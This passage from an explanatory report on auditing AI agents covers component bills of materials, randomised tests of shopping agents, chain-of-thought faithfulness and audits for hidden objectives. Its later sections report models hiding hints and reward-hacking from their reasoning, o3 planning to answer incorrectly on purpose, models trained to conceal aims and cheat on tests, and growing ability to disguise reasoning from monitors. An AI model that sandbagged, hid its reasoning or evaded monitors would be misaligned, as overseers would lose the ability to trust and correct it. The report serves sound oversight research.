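This concentration can make a fault easier to trace. Suppose a model company releases an update on Monday, and by Wednesday three unrelated shops, each with a different harness, find their agents approving late refunds. The shared model would be the likely cause. If only one shop had the problem, its own documents and settings would be a better place to start looking. Evaluators can also learn something about most of the market by studying a few models closely.

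But someone has to be able to make the comparison. Each shop sees only its own complaints and may spend weeks rewriting its instructions to fix a fault that began elsewhere. The same change may also cause late refunds in one product but no visible problem in another whose harness checks the date. Failures in several products are weaker evidence against their deployers than they seem, since one upstream change may explain them all.

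The Index is not detailed enough for this kind of tracing. It can show that a product uses Claude, but an auditor needs to know which version handled a particular request. Nine of the business platforms let customers choose between model companies, so two customers of the same product may be using models from different suppliers.

### A bill of materials for the refund agent

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins, could supply some of the missing detail. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects code they have bought.

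The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security organisation. Both are now formal standards, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), and both can describe models and datasets. Pepe and D'Amici (2026) report in *AIGen* that software that fills in the AI entries automatically is still scarce, and they present a program that does so.

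A bill of materials for the refund agent might contain the following invented entries. In SPDX or CycloneDX, each row would be a record with named fields that a program could search.

| Component | Supplier | Version | Fingerprint | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model company | Release of 3 March | Unknown (the shop has no copy) | Training data withheld |
| Harness | Software vendor | 4.2 | 9f3c… | Its own software components, in a linked list |
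| Standing instructions | Shop | 14 | b71e… | Last changed on 2 February |
| Returns documents | Shop | 10 January | 05da… | Two policy pages, with limits of 30 and 60 days |
| Refund tool | Payment company | 3 | Unknown (runs on the supplier's servers) | Refunds up to £300 without approval |

The fingerprint, usually called a hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one word of the standing instructions would change the hash, so an auditor could check whether today's file matches the one in the bill. If the model company announced a fault in its March release, the shop could search its bills and learn within minutes that it was affected. A careful reader might also notice the two policy pages.

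A real bill might be less helpful. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in July with partners in 13 other countries, allows a bill to omit files that are not code, so the shop could follow the guidance and still leave out both policy pages. CISA does ask whoever writes the bill to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, as the table does for the model. An auditor can ask for the withheld information, or a court can order its disclosure.

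### Official guidance, permissions and tools chosen at run time

CISA's guidance applies to AI systems but adds no elements specific to them. For those, it refers readers to a voluntary list of 50 elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The list covers the bill itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The group recognised that an AI system's level of autonomy is relevant to agents but decided not to make it a separate element. The list therefore has no obvious place for the refund agent's £300 limit, which is perhaps the most important fact about that agent.

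In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list of optional elements cannot serve as a minimum. They also consider some of the elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They acknowledge that one entry in their own shorter list, the origin of training data, will often be blank for the most widely used models because many leading model companies treat it as a trade secret. They would keep the entry anyway and have companies record the gap. European law already requires technical documentation for some AI systems, though not in the form of a bill of materials.

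*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials that also records an agent's permissions, credentials, approval rules, memory and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in such records for 13 open-source agents. By their count, their format covers 14 of 16 relevant features, compared with one for an ordinary software bill of materials and 1.5 for an AI bill of materials. They chose the features with agents in mind, so the size of the difference means little, but the existing formats do omit most of this information. They also made 33 changes to the records, such as removing an approval step, and their program identified all of them.

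That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the program compared one written record with another and would miss any permission that the record described wrongly. PocketOS would presumably have listed its Railway token as a way to manage web addresses, since Crane did not know that it could also delete a volume. PocketOS would have needed an accurate description from Railway or a test of the token to get this entry right.

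Tools that an agent finds while working are even harder to list. Twenty of the 30 indexed agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server sends the agent each tool's name and a plain-language description, which the model uses to decide which tool to call. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that such a server is therefore more than an installed package. Its operator could change what the agent does by rewording a description, and the name in the bill would stay the same.

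Fingerprints would help with this. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a CycloneDX-compatible list of an agent's add-on skills, with a fingerprint and permissions for each. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also proposes recording a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions whenever it loads them, but finds no CycloneDX field for this. Somebody still has to take a new fingerprint each time the agent connects, and a list written in advance can't include a service that the agent discovers during a task.

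A deployer could block every tool that is not on the list, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. If the deployer doesn't block them, the bill can list only what the agent started with, and the auditor has to get the rest from the trace. Frequent changes are a problem even for ordinary cloud software. CISA wants a new bill for every release, but concedes that this could overwhelm the companies that write and receive the bills. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill cannot fully describe how a system behaves at a given moment.

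### How sound components can make a faulty system

Even a complete and accurate bill might not reveal why an agent failed. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that interactions between components can cause problems, including some that no component shows when an auditor examines it alone. They use "cascade" for the process in which each component's output affects what the next one does.

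Their example is a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. This triggers an intervention plan, which a language model uses to write a suitably serious reply. Together, these steps have turned a passing complaint into a formal report about the employee's mental health.

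An ordinary audit of the outside service would find the service's own mistakes, but that may not be enough. Suppose staff send 1,000 messages, of which 10 describe a real crisis. The service catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. This could be a good first filter if a nurse reads the 59 flagged messages before anyone acts. If the employer's software instead files a report on every flag, about 50 people get a report they should not have. The service has performed as its supplier promised and the filing software has done what the employer asked, so the fault is in connecting the two without a nurse to check the flags.

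Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup to explain why such faults are hard to trace. A cook can easily remove one ingredient from a salad, but can't remove one from a blended soup to see whether it caused a bad taste. The taste may also come from the combination of ingredients.

The argument is persuasive as a warning, but Neumann and Singh present no experiment and do not estimate how often such failures occur. Many failures probably have a simpler cause. Railway's missing delay, for example, was a weakness an auditor could have found by looking at Railway alone.

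So an auditor working from documents cannot conclude that a product is good because the entries for each component are good. OpenAI's evaluations of its models cannot establish that an agent built on HubSpot Breeze is safe, and Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may take false assurance from documents about the model alone. An auditor also needs to know what each supplier assumes the others will do. In the chatbot example, the outside service's documentation should state that a person must check its flags, and the employer's records should show whether anyone does. An auditor who read both could find the mismatch without running a test. The G7 list does not include such assumptions, though they would fit naturally under its element for the flow of data between components.

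Documents cannot describe interactions that nobody anticipated, so someone also has to test the assembled product. Neumann and Singh caution that such a test may show that something went wrong but not why. A list of components would then help the auditor decide what to change before testing again. They suggest research directions, such as tracking data as it passes between components and comparing configurations, but give no procedure an auditor could use today. They also note that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around them. This is a fair reason for a supplier to keep some details out of a public index, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

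## Randomised tests of shopping agents: inferring decision rules from choices

Faults that come from combining components may appear only when someone runs the assembled agent and records what it does. Shopping agents, which choose products for a user, suit this kind of testing because every run ends in a single choice and the auditor can control everything on the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to run such tests. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their figures describe the agents of 2025.

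### The mock shop

The shop shows eight products on one page, in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The harness sends the model a screenshot and instructs it to choose a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements. The model explains its reasoning and then adds one product to the basket.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Between one and four products carried a "Sponsored" label. One of the others carried the shop's endorsement, "Overall Pick", and another carried a warning that only a few were left. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 usable choices.

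In a real shop, the products at the top of the page are often there because they are popular or good value. If an agent keeps buying them, an auditor can't tell whether it is responding to the position or the product. In the mock shop, the order is random, so over many pages good and bad products appear at the top equally often. If the agent still buys more from the top row, and the difference is too large to be luck, the position must be the cause. This reasoning holds whatever happens inside the model, so the auditor doesn't need the weights or the model company's help. But the test shows only which inputs change the choice, not how the model uses them to choose.

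### The conditional logit model

To separate the effects of many attributes that vary at once, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives each offer j on page i a utility U, a score for how strongly the offer attracts the agent's choice. In shortened form:

U_ij = β_top · top_ij + β_sponsored · sponsored_ij + β_price · ln(price_ij) + β_rating · rating_ij + … + θ_j

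P(agent chooses j on page i) = exp(U_ij) / Σ_k exp(U_ik)

Here top_ij is 1 if the offer is in the top row and 0 otherwise, and sponsored_ij is 1 if the offer is sponsored and 0 otherwise. The constant θ_j covers a product's fixed traits, such as its brand. Each β measures the effect of one attribute, and a program finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The second line has the same form as the formula that turns a language model's scores into word probabilities, but here the auditor estimates the scores from the recorded choices instead of reading them from inside the model.

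Suppose two offers are identical except that one is in the top row, and that β_top is 0.7. Everything else cancels out, which leaves exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01 for the top offer and exp(0) = 1 for the other. The agent therefore chooses the top offer in 2.01 / 3.01 ≈ 67% of runs. An auditor who observes a 67–33 split can work backwards to estimate β_top as ln(67/33) ≈ 0.7.

The researchers estimated the top-row effect at 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

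| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" endorsement | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gains an "Only a few left" warning | No clear effect | No clear effect | 7.3% |

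GPT-4.1 chose most often from the far-left column, Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right, so no single position was best for all three. The sponsored label lowers a product's chance of being chosen in a given position, but sellers who pay for the label usually get a better position too, so they may still gain overall.

Dividing the effect of a product's position by the effect of its price gives the price change that would offset a change in position. For Claude Sonnet 4, a move to the top row offsets a price rise of about 113%. This estimate may be unreliable because the experiment rarely raised a price by close to that much.

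The formula can also predict choices badly on pages unlike those it was fitted to. In a separate test, the researchers showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. The formula implies that GPT-4.1 would choose that product about 25% of the time, but the model chose it about 85% of the time, presumably because nothing else distinguished the products. So the coefficients summarise the agent's choices on a varied page and shouldn't be read as a rule stored in the model.

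The identical-product test is still useful because it has a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product in 29% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the product with a 1% discount in 9%. The main experiment can't show such mistakes. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that knowing which product a model selects doesn't establish how much the user benefits.

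### A reworded listing and a model update

Allouah and colleagues then tested whether a seller could exploit these patterns. They picked one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title, using only the product's real features. They reran the same 200 orderings of the page with the new title. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

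The averages include a few large changes, but three quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no clear change. The new title for a desk pad added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could be chance. A seller can change what the agent buys without providing any part of the agent, and possibly without making a false claim. An auditor who looks only at the agent's suppliers would miss this influence.

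Google unintentionally created another test when it replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products stayed the same, but the best-selling office lamp changed and one washing machine's market share fell by 25.6 percentage points. The effect of top-row placement went from slightly negative (−0.07) to clearly positive (0.59).

The researchers also repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed, but the top-row effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash had risen from 0.34 to 0.66, far more than chance would explain. The model's name had stayed the same, and an outsider can't tell whether Google had changed the model itself or how it ran it.

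### Do the results hold for other agents and newer models?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check because it uses a different shop and harness. Its software intercepts a website's pages and alters them before the agent receives them. The agent gets text instead of screenshots, can scroll and click, and has two product pages open. The software adds a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to the first page, the second or neither.

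Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, including some that reason at length before acting. Ratings, prices, product order and added lines of text all shifted the models' choices, in some cases by more than 90 percentage points. They also gave the same options to 30 people, whose choices shifted by 4 points for order, 5 for ratings, 9.4 for price and 9.9 for the added text. They call the agents strongly biased. That seems fair for order, but less so for price and ratings, since an agent with no other instructions has good reason to choose the cheaper or better-rated product.

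A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, supports some of the original findings in newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview). It again reports that position effects differ between models, sponsored labels reduce sales and endorsements increase them.

Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash on pictures of shelves holding 12 products. Being on the top shelf rather than the bottom one added between 0.66 and 1.18 to a product's utility, compared with 0.11 for people choosing from photographs. The estimate for GPT-6 Luna was 0.68, close to the 0.7 in the example above, but with a wide margin of error.

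Kim and colleagues also show how easily an auditor can detect a real effect but attribute it to the wrong cause. The models they tested picked a product by naming the letter next to it. In an ordinary layout, the product at the top left is also marked A, so a preference for the letter looks like a preference for the position. The researchers varied letters and positions separately and found that the letter A alone multiplied the odds of a choice by 2.3 to 8.8. When they turned the pictures upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

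The effect of price was less consistent. None of these three models responded clearly to price without a stated budget, although they could read the price tags almost perfectly, but they responded strongly when given one. The test differed from the mock shop in several ways (it had no ratings, for example), so this doesn't show that newer models are less sensitive to price.

Position effects may also depend on how long a model reasons. The 2025 experiment left out reasoning models, and Kim and colleagues had their models answer without a reasoning step. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found almost no position effect in most models it tested, but an advantage of about 26 points for the first hotel in Gemini 2.0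 Flash. Position will probably matter for some agents, but an auditor can't assume the size or direction of the effect without testing the agent.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose a shopping agent keeps buying overpriced products from the top of the page. To find out which supplier the pattern comes from, an auditor can replace the model while keeping the harness, instructions and products the same, then test the original model in another harness. If the pattern disappears with the new model but persists when the original model runs in the other harness, the model is the likely source. If every model shows the pattern in the original harness and none does in other harnesses, the likely source is the harness.

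Anthropic ran a model swap of this kind in a marketplace where agents bought and sold belongings for real people. According to Parekh in *AI*, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two versions of the market. In the other two, each person's agent was randomly assigned a model. Random assignment matters because people who choose a better model may also be better at bargaining.

Swapping components gives a clear answer only if their effects don't depend on each other. The problem appeared when Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain data list instead of the web page. The table shows the agent's chance of choosing a product after a "Sponsored" label is added to it, again starting from 10%.

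| How the agent receives the products | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the web page | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Plain data list | 5.4% | 1.8% |

An auditor who swapped the models on the web page would conclude that they treat sponsored products similarly. The same swap with the data list would suggest that GPT-4.1 avoids them far more. Neither finding would hold for the other set-up. The strong aversion appears only when GPT-4.1 is used with the list, so both the model and the list pass the but-for test, and it makes little sense to call either one "the" cause.

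The list experiment changed the order of the answer as well as the format. On the web page, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing, while in the list version it gave the product number first and a brief reason afterwards. Given what Wadi and Ma found about reasoning effort, the new order could account for part of the difference. A careful auditor would change the format and the order separately, and then both together.

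*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, tests every version of one factor with every version of the other, because an average effect is a fair summary only if the two don't interact. But the number of combinations grows quickly with more factors. Three models, three harnesses, three sets of instructions and three tool suppliers make 81 set-ups.

Many auditors can't run these swaps. A user of a finished product usually can't replace its model, and a model company may never see its customers' harnesses. Deployers are often better able to run the swaps, since most of the business platforms in the AI Agent Index offer a choice of models.

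### How many trials a test needs

The number depends mostly on the size of the effect. For a simple comparison of two versions, a common rule gives the number of runs of each as

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two choice rates. This gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a rate of 10% from one of 15%, the auditor needs about 680 runs of each version. To tell 10% from 11%, the auditor needs nearly 15,000. The mock shop managed with fewer because each page compared eight products and varied many attributes at once.

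With two models and two harnesses, an auditor needs about four times as many runs to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. If 1,360 runs are enough to compare the models, the auditor needs about 5,400 to find out whether the difference between them depends on the harness.

Repeating the same question many times also has limits. *The Popular Get More Popular* collected 38,400 rankings in one experiment, but they came from 24 questions, and the paper calculates its margins of error from those 24 questions. More repetitions would have made the result for each question more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether the results applied to other questions.

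Even a large sample can reveal little if the auditor uses a poor measure. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran 113,472 trials in which one of two matched products carried a sales message. Six messages won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, so they looked equally strong. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the message until the agent chose it only half the time, which took increases ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. The researchers also warn that if the auditor alternates the order of the products, an agent that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time and appear to have no preference.

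### Objections to behavioural tests

Choosing from a page of eight products with no reviews to read is very different from real shopping. Allouah and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to isolate the choice from failures in scrolling or clicking. Cherep and colleagues partly addressed the objection by letting their agents move around the site, but still limited them to two products. Neither test shows how often a real agent would reach such a choice. The vague instruction is probably a bigger limitation. When Kim and colleagues gave their three models a specific need that only one product met, the models chose that product on 90% to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position.

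An agent might also recognise a test and behave differently. Randomisation ensures a fair comparison between two versions of the test page, but it can't rule this out, because both versions may look equally fake. Altering real web pages before they reach the agent would make a test harder to spot. A deployer could go further and randomise the order of products for a small share of its real traffic, as many online shops already do with human customers. Outsiders can't do this without the deployer's help.

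Unannounced model updates, like the apparent change in Gemini 2.5 Flash, can make a result out of date within weeks. They can also spoil a test in progress. If an auditor runs one version of the test on Monday and the other on Thursday, the effect of an update on Wednesday will look like a difference between the versions. Alternating the two versions throughout avoids this problem, but the auditor still has to record the dates and repeat the test later.

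The hardest objection to answer is that the results depend on the deployer's instructions. Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, which made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 on the web page. When they also described the user as price-sensitive, the effect of price on GPT-4.1 became almost six times as large and the "Overall Pick" endorsement stopped having any clear effect. A deployer can also use instructions against the user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose e-books through the same chat interface. The model had neutral instructions for one group and was told to promote sponsored books for another, so any difference between those groups comes from the instructions.

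*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) shows that the user's wording also affects what models recommend. It tested models whose instructions nudged them towards a sponsored option, with and without a short request from the user for a comparison. Among 1,000 pairs of answers from open models, the request removed the sponsored recommendation in 465 and introduced one in 6.

An auditor therefore learns little about a particular deployer's agent by testing the bare model. Testing the finished product gives a result that holds for that product under the tested conditions, including any hidden instructions. But to find out whether a pattern comes from the deployer or the model company, the auditor must be able to see and change the instructions. The same is true of bias audits of hiring software, where the employer's settings may matter as much as the vendor's model.

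## Whether a model's stated reasons and internals reveal why it acted

Randomised tests don't show how a model gets from an input to a choice. To find out, an auditor can read the reasons the model wrote or examine the calculations inside it. Researchers have tested both approaches on cases where they already knew the answer.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers or calls a tool. This text's advantage as evidence over the PocketOS agent's later confession depends on how closely it matches what produced the action.

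### Hints that the reasoning left out

In the best-known test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and others were hidden data that seemed to contain it. If a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint, the hint had very probably changed its answer, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. The researchers counted how often the model's stated reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases.

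On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of cases.

These rates affect how much an auditor can infer when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a possible influence. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning doesn't mention the old policy page, and the auditor initially thought it equally likely that the page did or did not influence the decision. If the model mentions real influences 25% of the time and never mentions false ones, the probability that the page mattered falls only from 50% to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 43%. If the model mentions real influences 90% of the time, the probability falls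 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the results of hint tests vary dramatically with the model and the kind of influence, so an auditor would need the rate for the specific model and influence involved. Quiz questions with planted hints also do not closely resemble a customer's request, and the 2025 models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models did substantially better than models that do not reason at length, but the comparison used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

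Newer evidence is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

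### How researchers check the text against the calculation

Reasoning text can misrepresent a decision in several ways. The refund agent's model might decide on a refund as soon as it reads the customer's message and then write a justification. It might need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. It might also encode information in its choice or order of words that a human reader would miss.

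Davies and Bearman match each of these problems with a test. Hint tests can expose a justification that leaves out the real influence. To check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. To check for hidden content, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, its performance depended partly on the exact wording. No single test detects all these problems, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies published a full set of results.

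*Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that, in such tests, models can reach the right answer even when researchers disrupt their reasoning, and that measurements of internal activity suggest models often settle on an answer early. One group found that text after the first 70–85% of the reasoning had less and less effect on the answer. If that holds for agents, the closing lines may be the least informative part of the reasoning, even though readers would expect to find the decisive reason there.

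An auditor may not need a complete account, though. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether a model's reasoning on one question helps predict its answer to a similar one. The predictor, usually another model, sees the first question with the model's answer and reasoning.

The refund auditor could do the same without access to the model's weights. If the agent's reasoning cites a 60-day limit, a reader would predict a refund at 55 days and a refusal at 65. The auditor could test this by sending the agent both requests many times. If the agent refunded just as often at 65 days, the cited limit would probably not be the real reason. Random variation limits how well anyone can predict the agent's answer. If the agent grants a request in 60% of runs, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than 60% of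 the time.

The same work treats monitorability as a separate property. Here researchers change something that alters the model's answer, and a monitor (a person or program that reads only the reasoning) has to detect the influence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show with three open-weight models that evidence about the text and evidence about the internals can come apart:

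- In a study of security flaws in code, the researchers found internal activity that represented relevant information and influenced the result. Yet a monitor that had the correct answer to compare against did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict.
- In a study of hints from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

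A supplier can show that its model's reasoning is readable without showing that it is accurate. An auditor may also find a relevant signal inside the model even if nobody reading the reasoning trace would have noticed a problem.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

A more hopeful argument is that a conventional language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, so if a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The text then has to contain something the answer depends on.

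Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. They then made harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning and tried to get models to hide what they were doing. The models needed substantial help to hide it, such as detailed strategies written by people.

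The argument is convincing for elaborate plans but less useful for ordinary mistakes. An agent that spends hours working around a security system probably has to write something revealing. But a model needs very little computation to compare 45 days with a limit of 30 or 60, so the refund agent could have decided first and written plausible reasoning afterward. Many disputes that reach a deployer's auditor probably involve simple decisions like this one.

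Written reasoning can still reveal what no outcome would. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". The score alone would have looked like ignorance. In another case, the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and the result was the same as if it had never considered it. A harmful plan that a model writes down before carrying it out is much stronger evidence than an innocent explanation, which one would expect whether or not the model's reasons were innocent.

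The rest of the trace can also show that a failure came from the test rather than from the model's reasons. Kirgis and colleagues studied tests of 13 models working as airline customer service agents. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer or a required answer that broke the airline's policy. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that the agents completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An auditor who looked for the cause of the failures in the model's reasons would often have missed it.

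Models may also be getting better at hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and reported that it could do many more tasks with no written reasoning. According to media reports, the model runs the same layers repeatedly and so does more calculation before each piece of text, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Google DeepMind also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though it still considered the reasoning legible and informative.

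OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could also control the content of its reasoning much better than two earlier models. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt, while Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that a model's ability to disguise its reasoning does not show that it does so. But an auditor can no longer rule out disguise by assuming that models are bad at it.

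Training can make a model's stated reasons less reliable. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. An auditor should therefore ask the model company whether it trained on the content of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that outsiders often cannot verify the answer.

### A model trained to conceal its aim

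Looking inside the model seems to avoid the problem of misleading text. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to pursue an undisclosed aim and asking several teams of investigators to find it.

The aim was to exploit biases in the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. Further training taught it not to reveal the aim when asked.

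Three of the four teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, which researchers try to match to recognisable topics. For example, one feature might be active mainly when the text concerns reward models, and an investigator could then look for training documents that activate it.

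The exercise supports the case for deep access, but it involved one model and four teams. It is also hard to tell from the exercise how much access to the weights helped and how much access to the training data did. An investigator who finds documents describing the hidden aim has a large advantage over one who has only the weights, and a supplier might release the weights while keeping its training data secret.

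### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could investigate many models repeatedly. The researchers built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained every version not to reveal its behaviour. One version gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers.

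The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, which counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access this requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Messages and standing instructions | 35.5% |
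| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | The same | 30.9% |
| A second model writing varied passages for the target to continue | Requests outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model varying the prompts, with the target writing the user's next message | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| A second model supplying varied opening words for the target's answers | Control over how answers begin | 51.6% |
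| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. They relied on a second model to supply varied prompts, and without it the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. An investigator that had the text-continuation tool but no second model did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

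A customer might not be able to use these tools, even though Sheshadri and colleagues call them "black-box". A company that offers its model only through a chat service can refuse requests outside the chat format or prevent users from choosing the first words of an answer. The shop that deploys the refund agent might have to ask its model supplier for this access, though not for the weights.

Tools that used the internals helped with some models. With models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one of these models, ordinary chat exposed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Supplying varied opening words exposed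 it in 15 of 16.

The tools were much less useful on harder targets. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents a problem that arises by accident in a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small, recognisable change in the model.

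Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look better than they would in a real audit, since an auditor who accused a supplier of ten faults and was right about one would not be very persuasive. Every model in the set also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates do not show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one. False accusations are a risk because the change meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

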